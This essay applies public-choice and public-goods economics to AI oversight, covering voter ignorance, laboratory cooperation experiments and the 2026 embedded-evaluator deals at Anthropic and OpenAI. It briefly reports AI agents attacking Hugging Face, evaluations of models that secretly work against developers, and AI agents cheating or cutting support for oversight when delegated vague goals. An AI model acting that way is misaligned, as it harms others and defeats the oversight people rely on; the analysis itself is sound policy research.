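The figure of a tenth of a cent assumes that the voter counts only her own gain. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2008) argued in *Vote for Charity's Sake* that a vote in a battleground state in an American presidential election could be worth $30,000 to $50,000 to other people. Science News' *Counting how votes count* illustrates the reasoning by multiplying a benefit of $100 to each of 300 million people by a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, which gives $3,000. A benefit of $1,000 each gives $30,000.

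The size of the country hardly affects the expected total benefit of a vote, because doubling the electorate may halve the chance that the vote is decisive but also doubles the number of people who benefit. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman, 2024) discusses Toby Ord's proof that, unless the result is a foregone conclusion, this chance cannot be much lower than one divided by the number of voters.

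An altruist who votes by guessing is as likely to do harm as good, so the $30,000 gives her a reason to study as well as to vote. If reading makes her 5 percentage points more likely to choose well, it is worth $1,500 to the country, which easily justifies spending an evening on it.

But the $1,000 covers everything a president does. If the candidates' policies on AI oversight differ by only $10 per person, the same improvement on that subject is worth $15, and far less in a state where one party always wins. Altruism is therefore a good answer to Downs on the largest questions, but a weak one on the many small failures that oversight has to catch.

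### Ignorance, irrationality and lack of access

In *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, Caplan (2001) argued that ignorance alone cannot explain why voters are so often biased and so certain. He proposed that people also choose how carefully to reason, and indulge comforting beliefs when being wrong does them no harm. A surgeon who believed he operated just as well when drunk would soon face lawsuits, but he could hold an equally foolish belief about trade policy without suffering for it.

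In Caplan's example, a policy would cost every voter $1,000, but each gets $10 worth of satisfaction from believing in it. As long as a voter's chance of deciding the election is below 1 in 100, that satisfaction exceeds the expected cost of voting for the policy. Everyone therefore votes for it and ends up $990 worse off.

Biased voters harm elections much more than voters who are merely ignorant. If 10% of voters are well informed and the rest guess at random, the guesses split evenly and the informed voters decide the result. But if 60% of the uninformed make the same mistake, the worse candidate wins with 54% of the vote, even if every informed voter opposes him. A widespread belief that computers are neutral, or that AI is behind every lost job, could have this effect on a vote about AI lending.

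The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman replied, in Cato Unbound's *The Answer May Be Libertarianism* (2006), that Caplan's data show only ignorance of economics, which elites may share. *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance* adds that people do not choose this ignorance. That seems right for much of what AI does, since a borrower who has never heard that software scores her application has not weighed the benefits of studying it.

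Even motivated citizens sometimes can't get the information they need. A citizen could spend a month investigating her bank's lending system and learn nothing because the bank keeps its records private. A disclosure law would help her, but it would do little for people who have no reason to read what the bank publishes.

### Why AI makes learning harder

Citizens also struggle to judge drug safety or monetary policy, so the difficulties of understanding AI are partly a matter of degree. One difficulty is that AI models are opaque, so learning how they make decisions takes more effort. A loan officer could explain a refusal in a sentence, whereas finding out why a model refuses certain borrowers may take tests on thousands of applications.

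When AI systems change rapidly, a citizen has to keep spending time learning how they work. If she needs ten hours to understand a system that a bank keeps for ten years, she spends an average of one hour a year. If the bank replaces the system every six months and she has to start again each time, she spends twenty hours a year.

Downs thought voters judge a government mainly by how they have fared since the last election, rather than by studying every party's programme. Diffuse harms undermine this method because voters may not notice them. If a pricing system wrongly added $3 to the bills of 2 million customers, it would overcharge them by $6 million in total, but few would spot the charge, and those who did could not tell it from an ordinary price rise. Neighbours can gossip about a loan officer who treats people badly, but applicants whom a model has refused may never discover that they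 have anything in common.

### Good decisions by voters who know little

Perhaps each citizen needs to know only a little. Martinelli (2003), in *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?*, modelled an election between two options, one of which is better for most voters. Each voter can form an opinion that is right with probability ½ + x, at a cost C(x). As the electorate grows, a single vote matters less, so the x that voters choose falls towards zero.

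The majority can still become more reliable, because luck also matters less in a large electorate. With ten times as many voters, random variation in the share of votes shrinks by a factor of about 3.2. In one of Martinelli's examples, each voter's edge over a coin toss falls from 8.2 percentage points to 3.2, a factor of only about 2.5. The result depends on how cheap it is to learn a very little:

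| Cost of learning | Majority wrong, 101 voters | Majority wrong, 1,001 voters | Majority wrong, unlimited voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ (a little learning costs almost nothing) | 4.7% | 2.0% | 0% |
| x² (a little learning costs more) | 25.8% | 25.8% | 25.9% |

If even the smallest step towards an informed opinion takes more than negligible effort, nobody in a large enough electorate takes it, and the majority is right no more often than a coin toss. Martinelli thinks the favourable case, in which that step takes almost no effort, is realistic because people come across politics every day and need only give it a little attention. That is plausible for a candidate's record on taxes, but much less so for a bank's lending model, where the first useful fact may be in a technical report.

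Heese, in *On Political Information and Culture*, also found that Martinelli's model has a second equilibrium if voters lean towards one option before they learn anything. In this equilibrium, voters learn too little and the favourite wins whether or not it is better. Voters have little reason to learn when the contest is lopsided, and it stays lopsided because so few of them learn. Heese suggests that social norms determine which equilibrium a country ends up in. This might explain why campaigns that only give voters facts have had limited effects.

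In a laboratory experiment in Mexico City, Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues (2014, *Ignorance and Bias in Collective Decisions*) put people into committees of three or seven and let each member buy a clue about the right answer before voting. Members bought fewer clues than the theory predicts, and many who had bought none voted anyway when they would have done better to abstain. The statistical model that fitted best treated about 40% of members as following a hunch. A vote often matters in groups this small, so a negligible chance of being decisive cannot fully explain why people stay uninformed.

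Martinelli's result doesn't require any voters to be experts, but their mistakes must be largely independent. If a thousand people ask the same AI assistant and it is wrong, counting their votes will not correct the error. Voters need many separate sources, such as a friend who works at the bank or a cousin whose application the bank refused. Automation removes some of those sources. Someone also has to devise a better policy before anyone can vote for it.

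### Shortcuts and fire alarms

Voters can also copy people who know more. *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia 1994) reports a survey of Californians who faced five complicated ballot measures on insurance reform. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew where the insurance industry stood voted much as well-informed people did. The survey's knowledge score gave credit for some unanswered questions, and correcting this weakens the resemblance but does not remove it.

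The shortcut worked because insurers had paid people to work out what each measure would cost them, and voters had a fair idea of what insurers wanted. An AI company's position is harder to interpret, since the company might support a strict rule because it would hurt smaller rivals more. Voters would learn more from someone who understands the systems and has no stake in them, but many of the people with that expertise work for the companies.

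McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, contrasted two ways Congress can oversee government agencies. In "police patrols", members of Congress look for misconduct themselves. With "fire alarms", Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain and acts when they do. Fire alarms save legislators' time and direct it to problems that someone cares about. A Congress that conducts few inspections may therefore be overseeing agencies quite effectively.

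People have to notice a harm before they can raise the alarm about it. A trade union whose members compare notes will soon discover that a new scheduling system is cutting their hours, but 2 million customers who each lose $3 will not notice. Companies that profit from weak rules, meanwhile, are well organised to raise alarms about strict ones. A legislature could require firms to tell people when AI has made a decision about them, give reasons, and send complaints to a shared register. More of the people affected would then be informed, but someone would still have to look for patterns in the register, as local reporters once did with complaints about town halls.

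### What people know and whom they trust

General political knowledge is patchy. Caplan reproduces figures from the 1990s in which 94% of American adults knew that a president's term lasts four years, but only 46% could name their member of Congress. The share who could explain how their bank uses AI is probably not much higher.

Familiarity with chatbots is a poor guide to how well people understand AI-run institutions. About half of American adults now use chatbots (The Next Web, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 2026), but a person can ask one for recipes every day without learning anything about the model that sets her insurance premium.

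Trust is easier to measure. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Respondents said how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively and in companies to develop and use it responsibly:

| Confidence | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit | 7% | 5% | 8% | 8% |
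| Some | 22% | 20% | 24% | 25% |
| Not too much or none | 62% | 67% | 59% | 59% |
| Not sure | 9% | 7% | 8% | 6% |

Few people trust either, which makes shortcuts harder to use, because a voter has to believe somebody. Very few said they were not sure, although most can have had little direct evidence about AI regulation. Some may have judged the government of the day instead. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats are now more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal from the earlier survey. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. Party loyalty is an easy shortcut, but voters who rely on it learn little about whether regulators can read a lending model's logs.

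### Citizens' assemblies

A government cannot compel everyone to be well informed, as Downs observed, but it can pay a few people to learn. A citizens' assembly does this by choosing residents by lot, giving them time and expert witnesses, and asking them for a recommendation.

Downs's calculation gives a very different result for a member of an assembly. In an assembly of 101 people, if the other 100 are each equally likely to vote either way, they split evenly about 8% of the time. With the same $10,000 stake, and a government that always follows the recommendation, a member's vote is worth about $800 to her instead of a tenth of a cent. But if each of the others has a 60% chance of favouring the same side, the chance of an even split drops to about 1%, and a government that often ignores assemblies lowers the value further. Even so, a member has far more reason to listen to the evidence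 than a voter does, and her daily payment covers some of her time.

In 2004, British Columbia selected 160 residents, paid them $150 a day, and had them spend most of a year studying its voting system. They recommended a new one. Nearly 58% of voters supported it in a referendum the following year, but it failed because the government had required 60%. The experiment shows that ordinary people will master a dry, technical subject when they are paid and their opinion counts. However, it had no control group, and voting systems change far more slowly than AI.

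An assembly on AI lending would depend even more on other people's oversight. Its members could question a bank's engineers, but they would need records the bank might not want to hand over and independent experts to tell them which answers were evasive. The assembly would also disband after a few months, while the bank kept updating its model. Paying 101 members $150 a day for 20 days would cost only about $300,000, or less than 10 cents per voter in an electorate of 4 million.

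## Laboratory evidence on voluntary contributions

If every voter in that electorate gave 10 cents, the assembly could meet without any government money. Free-rider theory predicts that hardly anyone would give, because one person's 10 cents doesn't noticeably change whether the assembly meets. Yet people give to charities and write encyclopaedia articles without pay. Since the 1970s, experimenters have measured this generosity by giving people real money and a chance to free-ride.

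### The standard game

In a common version of the public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens, which are worth money at the end. Each decides privately how many to keep and how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who gave nothing. A player who gives g tokens ends with

20 − g + 0.4 × (everyone's contributions added together)

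| What the players do | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All four give 20 | 32 | – |
| Three give 20 | 24 | 44 |
| Two give 20 | 16 | 36 |
| One gives 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Nobody gives | – | 20 |

A player who gives a token gets 0.4 back, so she loses 0.6 whatever the others do. The other three players gain 0.4 each. Self-interested players who understand the game therefore give nothing and end with 20 tokens each, although they would each have had 32 if everyone had given everything.

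### How much people give

In twelve experiments run by telephone and post, Marwell and Ames (1981), in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, found far more giving than experts had predicted. In the first, 32 high-school students in Wisconsin each had 225 tokens and believed they were in a group of 80. A token was worth 1 cent to a student who kept it and about 2.2 cents to the whole group if the student gave it. The students gave 42% of their tokens, and in most variations participants gave between 40% and 60%. Five of the six experts said that theory implied almost no giving, though the experts' own forecasts averaged about 20%.

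When Marwell and Ames made each token worth five times as much, giving fell to between 28% and 35%. In another variation, first-year graduate students in economics gave only 20%, and more than a third of them would not say what a fair contribution was or gave an answer too complex to classify. A bank deciding whether to help fund an audit of its industry has a lot of money at stake and employs people trained to compare costs with returns, so these lower figures are probably a better guide to its behaviour than 42%. However, there were only 32 economics students, and the high-stakes results varied with who conducted the interviews.

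These students mostly made a single decision. People who play repeatedly start at a similar level and then give less. *Public Goods: A Survey of Experimental Research* (Ledyard 1994) describes two early experiments in which contributions fell from 50% to 9% and from 68% to 8%. The fall depends heavily on how much a contributor gets back. In a third, ten-round experiment, contributions fell from 43% to 17% when each token contributed returned 0.3 to every player, but only from 60% to 57% when it returned 0.75.

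*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) tested the common expectation that free-riding gets worse as a group grows, using 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. When each token contributed returned 0.3 tokens to every member, the groups of 40 and 100 gave more than the smaller ones. At a return of 0.75, size made no clear difference. But a token that returns 0.3 to each of 100 people creates 30 tokens for the group, and few real public goods return that much. Cutting the return to 0.03 in groups of 40, so that each token created only 1.2, substantially reduced contributions.

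In the earlier example of 1,000 firms and a monitoring programme that costs 500, a firm that paid for the first step would get back 2. That is a private return of 0.004 per unit spent, while all the firms together get back 4 per unit. None of the experiments by Isaac and colleagues combined such a small private return with such a large shared one. Their results suggest that both matter. Groups of four with a private return of 0.75 gave more than groups of ten with a private return of 0.3, although a token created 3 for the group in each case. The large groups' generosity is encouraging, but it offers little reassurance about goods that return almost nothing to each contributor.

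### Why giving declines

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had 44 students in Zurich play the standard game once. Each student filled in a table with the amount she would give for every possible average contribution by the other three members of her group. The experimenters then picked one student in each group at random and used her table to set her contribution, so everyone had a reason to take the table seriously.

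Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Thirteen gave nothing, no matter what the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less, and three fitted none of these patterns. Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly, and most gave a little less.

This mixture of people can explain the decline. Suppose three players always match the average the rest of their group gave in the previous round, while the fourth gives nothing. If the three start at 10 tokens each, each sees an average of 6.7 and gives that in the second round. They give 4.4 in the third round, 3 in the fourth and 2 in the fifth, so one free-rider has reduced the other players' giving by 80%. If 30% of people are free-riders, about three-quarters of randomly formed groups of four contain at least one.

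An older explanation is that people give at first because they misunderstand the game, and stop as they learn. In the standard game players cannot give less than zero, so any mistake by a self-interested player looks like generosity. Palfrey and Prisbrey, in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, note that people also seem to give up money out of spite, which is hard to explain by kindness. When Palfrey and Prisbrey varied the returns from round to round, they found much more free-riding than usual and little decline in contributions. Perhaps the changing returns made people pay attention to their incentives. If so, some of the usual giving comes from inattention.

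But learning cannot fully explain why giving declines. When the economist James Andreoni restarted a game after giving had declined, people began giving again, though they are unlikely to have forgotten how to free-ride. According to Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Andreoni later attributed the decline to "frustrated attempts at kindness". Isaac and colleagues also ran games of 40 and 60 rounds with very experienced players, who had a sheet explaining which choices earned the most. These players still began by giving more than half their tokens, and their giving declined more slowly when more rounds remained. Learning alone would not explain the slower decline, because ten rounds should teach players as much in a long game as in a short one.

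Confusion and kindness probably both contribute to early giving in the laboratory. Companies are unlikely to fund oversight measures such as an incident database by mistake, so the giving that comes from confusion would largely disappear. Conditional cooperation might survive if managers care about fairness or about what other companies do.

Conditional cooperators need to know what others give. In a field experiment on charitable donations, people gave more, on average, when they knew that many others had given. Players in a laboratory can count the tokens others contribute, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company's "safety" budget pays for research that helps everyone or for work that mainly improves its product. They can see whether a company takes part in a public exercise such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, where the share of companies willing to write their own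 report has fallen sharply. Conditional cooperation could explain this fall, since each company that drops out makes it easier for the next to do so, but companies may also have had reasons unrelated to what others did.

### Punishment

In the standard game, a conditional cooperator can do little about a free-rider except stop giving, which also hurts the other contributors. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players assign punishment points after each round, once they had seen what every member of their group had given. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for the round. Assigning two points to the same person cost the punisher 2 tokens, and assigning ten cost 30.

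The 112 students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group, while others joined a new group each round and so had almost no chance of benefiting later from a free-rider's better behaviour. The table gives the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
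| Same groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same groups, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of players contributed all their tokens in the final round when they could punish each other, whereas 53% contributed nothing when they could not. Players who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which cut their earnings by about two-thirds. People will evidently pay to punish free-riders even when they gain nothing materially from it.

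Players may also punish people who give generously. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports results from a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 groups, from Boston and Melbourne to Athens and Muscat. A player could spend 1 token to make another player lose 3. In some places, players punished those who gave as much as they did, or more, as harshly as they punished free-riders. One motive was revenge, since players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round punished generous players more in the next. With punishment available, average giving ranged from 29% of the tokens in the least cooperative place to 90% in the most cooperative. Punishment of generous players was more common in countries with weak rule of law and weak norms against behavior such as tax evasion.

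The participants were all students, so they may not represent their countries. But people who contribute to oversight also face retaliation. Most of the employees known by name to have exposed corporate fraud said they had suffered for it at work. Similarly, other companies could stop doing business with a firm whose published tests embarrassed the industry. Adding opportunities for punishment may therefore reduce oversight unless the law protects the people who supply it.

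Punishment also uses up money. In 2008, Gächter, Renner and Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds to test whether the gains from punishment exceed this loss. In their groups of three, each contributed token returned 0.5 to every member, and a player could pay 1 to reduce another player's earnings by 3. Each such punishment lowers the group's total earnings by 4, while each extra token contributed raises them by 0.5. The group therefore recovers the loss once the punishment has brought in eight extra tokens, which takes four rounds if a free-rider responds by contributing two more tokens per round.

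National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reports that in the long game, the gains from cooperation grew while people needed to punish less, and both groups and individuals ended up better off. Cooperation became less orderly near the end, when some players tried to get away with contributing less and others punished because nobody would have time to respond. Banks that expect to deal with one another for decades are in a situation somewhat like the long game. AI companies that expect one of them to gain a decisive lead within a few years may behave as though the last round is near.

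Two further findings make the long-run benefit of punishment less certain for oversight. In another experiment, where players had imperfect information about who had contributed, the usual form of punishment raised contributions only modestly and reduced average earnings because people kept punishing throughout the game. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point to evolutionary models in which punishment is less likely to raise a group's earnings, even in the long run, when players have more punishment strategies to choose from. Companies can retaliate, and they often cannot see what their rivals contribute, so punishment by other companies is likely to work less well for oversight than for tokens in the laboratory.

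### Promises

Talking costs less than punishing, and it works surprisingly well in small groups. In an experiment that Ledyard describes, letting people discuss the game raised contributions from 31% to about 71%, even though promises were not binding. In another experiment, the effect lasted over many rounds, with groups that could talk averaging more than 80%.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes and colleagues thought that discussion works by letting people exchange promises, by giving them a sense of belonging to a group, or both. Their results suggested that people felt bound by their promises only once everyone had promised, which happened in only about half of the fourteen-person groups. They also found that the benefit of discussion depended on who would receive the money. After a discussion, people gave 79% when it went to their own group and 30% when it went to a similar group in another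 room.

The second result is discouraging for oversight that mainly helps outsiders. The managers of a few leading AI companies could meet and agree to pay for research on a fault that threatens them all, but they have less reason to feel bound to borrowers they have never met. Companies also differ greatly in size and in what they stand to gain, and Ledyard reports that such differences tend to reduce giving when players know about them.

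An experiment with groups of six suggests that promises also need checking. Some players could announce what they intended to give, and some learned afterwards what others had given. Announcements raised giving from 46% to 59% among players who received this information, but lowered it from 60% to 34% among those who did not. Ledyard was not sure how to interpret this pattern, especially since players with neither information nor announcements gave about as much as those with both. But it gives some reason to doubt that AI companies' public pledges will sustain contributions if nobody can verify them.

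Players in the laboratory also know exactly what a token returns, and they usually see the result within minutes. Someone who pays to train auditors may wait ten years for the benefit and may never know which disasters the auditors prevented. A conditional cooperator who sees no result could easily conclude that others have stopped contributing, or that the project was never worth the money.

### When AI agents decide what to give

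Companies increasingly let AI agents buy and negotiate for them, so agents may also come to decide how much to contribute to shared projects. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play a repeated public goods game and choose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Some models kept contributions high, some gave less over time, and others followed a fixed strategy whatever happened. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated less well than some simpler models. The reasoning models included OpenAI's o1 series, which is now very old, so newer models may behave differently.

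People may also ask an agent to do things they would hesitate to do themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues let people earn money by having a machine cheat for them. People requested more cheating when they could give the machine a general goal instead of exact instructions. Cheating is different from free-riding, but a manager who tells an agent to minimise costs could end the company's support for an incident database without deciding to. An agent with perfect intent alignment would also end that support if its principal wanted it to.

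Delegation could also make cooperation easier. The tables the Zurich students filled in were in effect instructions to an agent, and half of the students chose to give more when others did. A company could tell its agent to match what other companies pay, if the agent could verify their payments. Three agents that match one another and start at 10 would keep giving 10. If a fourth company contributed nothing, the three agents' contributions would fall to 2 by the fifth round, as people's would, but agents could play those five rounds in a few seconds.

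## Whether large stakeholders will pay for oversight

Players in the standard game all have the same amount at stake, but stakes in real groups are often less equal. If a company, foundation or government has enough at stake in AI oversight to pay for it alone, as the very large firm in the monitoring example did, it matters less that everyone else free-rides.

### Privileged groups

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a public good to provide some of it even when that member bears the full cost. Olson thought such a group would still provide too little, because the large member stops buying when its own gain from another unit no longer covers the price, and the small members contribute little or nothing.

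Suppose that stakeholder i values a supply G of oversight at bᵢ × ln G, and that each unit costs 1. One more unit is then worth bᵢ/G to that stakeholder. If the largest b is 10, the stakeholder with that b buys units until 10/G equals 1, which happens at 10 units. A stakeholder with a b of 9 would have bought 9 units alone, but with 10 already there, another is worth only 0.9 to it, so it buys nothing, and neither does anyone with a smaller b. If all the b's add up to 100, Samuelson's condition is 100/G = 1, so the best amount is 100 units, ten times what the group gets.

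In this example, the share of the best amount that the group gets always equals the largest stakeholder's share of the total. A stakeholder with 60 of the 100 would buy 60 units. A company could therefore have billions of dollars at stake in AI oversight and still buy far too little, if everyone else together had much more at stake. (The exact proportion depends on the logarithm, but the supply would be too low for any stakeholder that ignores other people's benefits.)

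Outside money may add less oversight than its donors hope. If the largest stakeholder would buy 10 units of oversight on its own and a foundation gives 4, the stakeholder needs to buy only 6, so the total stays at 10. The total rises only if the foundation gives more than 10 units.

Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian proved a more general version of this crowding-out in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). Suppose a government taxes contributors to a public good, takes no more from any of them than they were already giving, and spends the money on the same good. Each contributor cuts her gift by the amount of her tax, so the total stays the same. But taxing people who gave nothing raises the total in their model, because contributors react to the extra supply as if they had become richer and spend part of that gain on the good.

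Donors cut their gifts much less than the theory predicts. Bruce Kingma found in 1989 that an extra dollar of government support for American public radio stations displaced about 14 cents of donations, perhaps because people enjoy giving. Companies probably behave more as the theory predicts, since a bank that buys an audit to avoid a loss has no reason to pay for one that somebody else has already provided.

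### Allies, shareholders and insurers

Olson and Richard Zeckhauser tested the idea on NATO, whose members all benefit when one of them deters an attack. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), they found that larger members tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence. In 1964 the United States spent about 9% and Luxembourg less than 2%. Portugal was an exception, a small member that spent heavily because it was fighting colonial wars in Africa that did little for its allies. The overall pattern fits the prediction that a large member pays more than its share, though the sample was only 14 countries and later researchers found that the pattern weakened after the 1960s.

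Shareholders face a similar problem. If an investigation would raise a company's value by $20 million, someone with 0.01% of the shares gains $2,000, and someone with 10% gains $2 million. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control* (1986) that large shareholders therefore have reason to monitor managers. Of 456 large American companies they examined, 354 had at least one shareholder with 5% or more of the shares.

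Many of the largest shareholders are managers of index funds, which hold every company in a stock market index. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argued in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019) that these managers have little reason to monitor those companies. Suppose a manager's funds hold 7% of a company worth $10 billion, and better monitoring would raise the company's value by 1%. The funds' investors would gain $7 million. If the manager charges a fee of 0.1% a year, it would gain $7,000 a year. It would gain no advantage over rival index funds, because they own the same company. Bebchuk and Hirst estimated that each of the three largest managers spent less than 0.2% of its fee income on stewardship, meaning monitoring, voting and talking to companies. Jill Fisch and colleagues replied that index funds also compete with funds that choose which shares to buy, and so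 have some reason to care about performance. But a large stake does not lead to much monitoring when whoever decides how much to monitor receives almost none of the benefit.

Insurers have been better at paying for oversight, because they bear the losses it prevents. In the 1890s, fire insurers in Chicago worried about the new electric wiring and backed an engineer, William Merrill, who tested electrical products for them. His workshop became Underwriters Laboratories, which later supported itself on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested. American car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959 and still fund it. In 2012 the institute introduced a test for crashes that hit only a front corner of the car, and three of the first 11 models earned a rating of acceptable or better. Anyone can read the ratings, including customers of insurers that pay nothing.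 The institute's funders pay anyway, because safer cars mean fewer claims and because they share the cost through their associations.

This precedent would fit AI best if insurers covered the damage that AI systems do, because they would then save money when a test prevented it. But in November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers, including Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from business policies.

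### What large payers spend

AI companies now have some reason to pay for oversight. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other incidents followed. In September Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. The published sums vary a lot in what they cover.

| Payer | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
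| Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture | At least $1 billion each over five years | Building capacity to evaluate advanced AI |
| Donors to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | About $71 million in commitments over six months | Tests, risk assessments and investigations of incidents |
| British government | About £66 million a year, as of 2025 | Its AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI | $25 billion, with no schedule | Health research and "AI resilience" |

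The first sum is what Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture presumably hopes to sell evaluations, so its half is partly a business investment. METR announced its commitments in August 2026. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation did not say how much of its $25 billion would go to AI resilience, which covers much more than outside oversight.

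Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent around $400 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, mostly for AI. If Anthropic and Accenture spread their money evenly, they will invest about $400 million a year, a thousandth of that. The large payers could therefore afford to spend much more on oversight, but the ratio does not prove that oversight is undersupplied, because a good test may cost very little compared with the system it examines.

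Crowding-out does not seem to have been a problem in September, since OpenAI followed Anthropic's promise with one of its own instead of cutting back. One reason may be that an evaluation of Anthropic does little to reassure people about OpenAI. Each company gets a private benefit from its own evaluators that no rival can supply. New test methods are different because every company can use them.

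### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent evaluators used to test mostly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally long before selling it. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, where they can follow training and talk to staff.

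In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

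METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, a broader right than the one it had described in October. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster.

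Outsiders therefore learned what METR had concluded, but could not check most of its reasons. The conclusions are still very valuable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build its own successors. Anthropic's reason for the redactions may be good, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the risk worse. But they also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and a reader cannot tell which motive mattered more.

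OpenAI chose four organisations and named them on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
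| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults | Six weeks; no published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

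OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these rights to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential.

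Such rights give readers some reason to be suspicious of a refusal, just as buyers suspect a seller who stays silent when other sellers disclose. They work less well when the company has an innocent reason for secrecy, as Anthropic may have had. They also help only with facts that an evaluator has heard about. According to NPR, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it, unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance. Many employees would hesitate to speak up on those terms, which matters because employees exposed more corporate frauds than any other group in the study by Dyck and colleagues.

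Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks the assessors need to hear from staff to learn what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

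*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as not comparable to an employee's, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the complete findings, including those on internal models. The board can act on them, but regulators cannot learn from them, and neither can rivals with the same fault.

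By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of Apollo's assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted it as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Either way, Apollo needs OpenAI's permission to widen the scope.

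### Who decides what to examine

A large payer also chooses which kind of oversight to buy. Suppose the largest stakeholder in the worked case is an AI company whose b of 10 consists of 9 for tests of whether its models obey the company and 1 for studies of how the models affect borrowers. For society, the tests have a b of 40 and the studies a b of 60. The company buys 9 units of tests and 1 unit of studies, which is 22.5% of the tests society should have but less than 2% of the studies.

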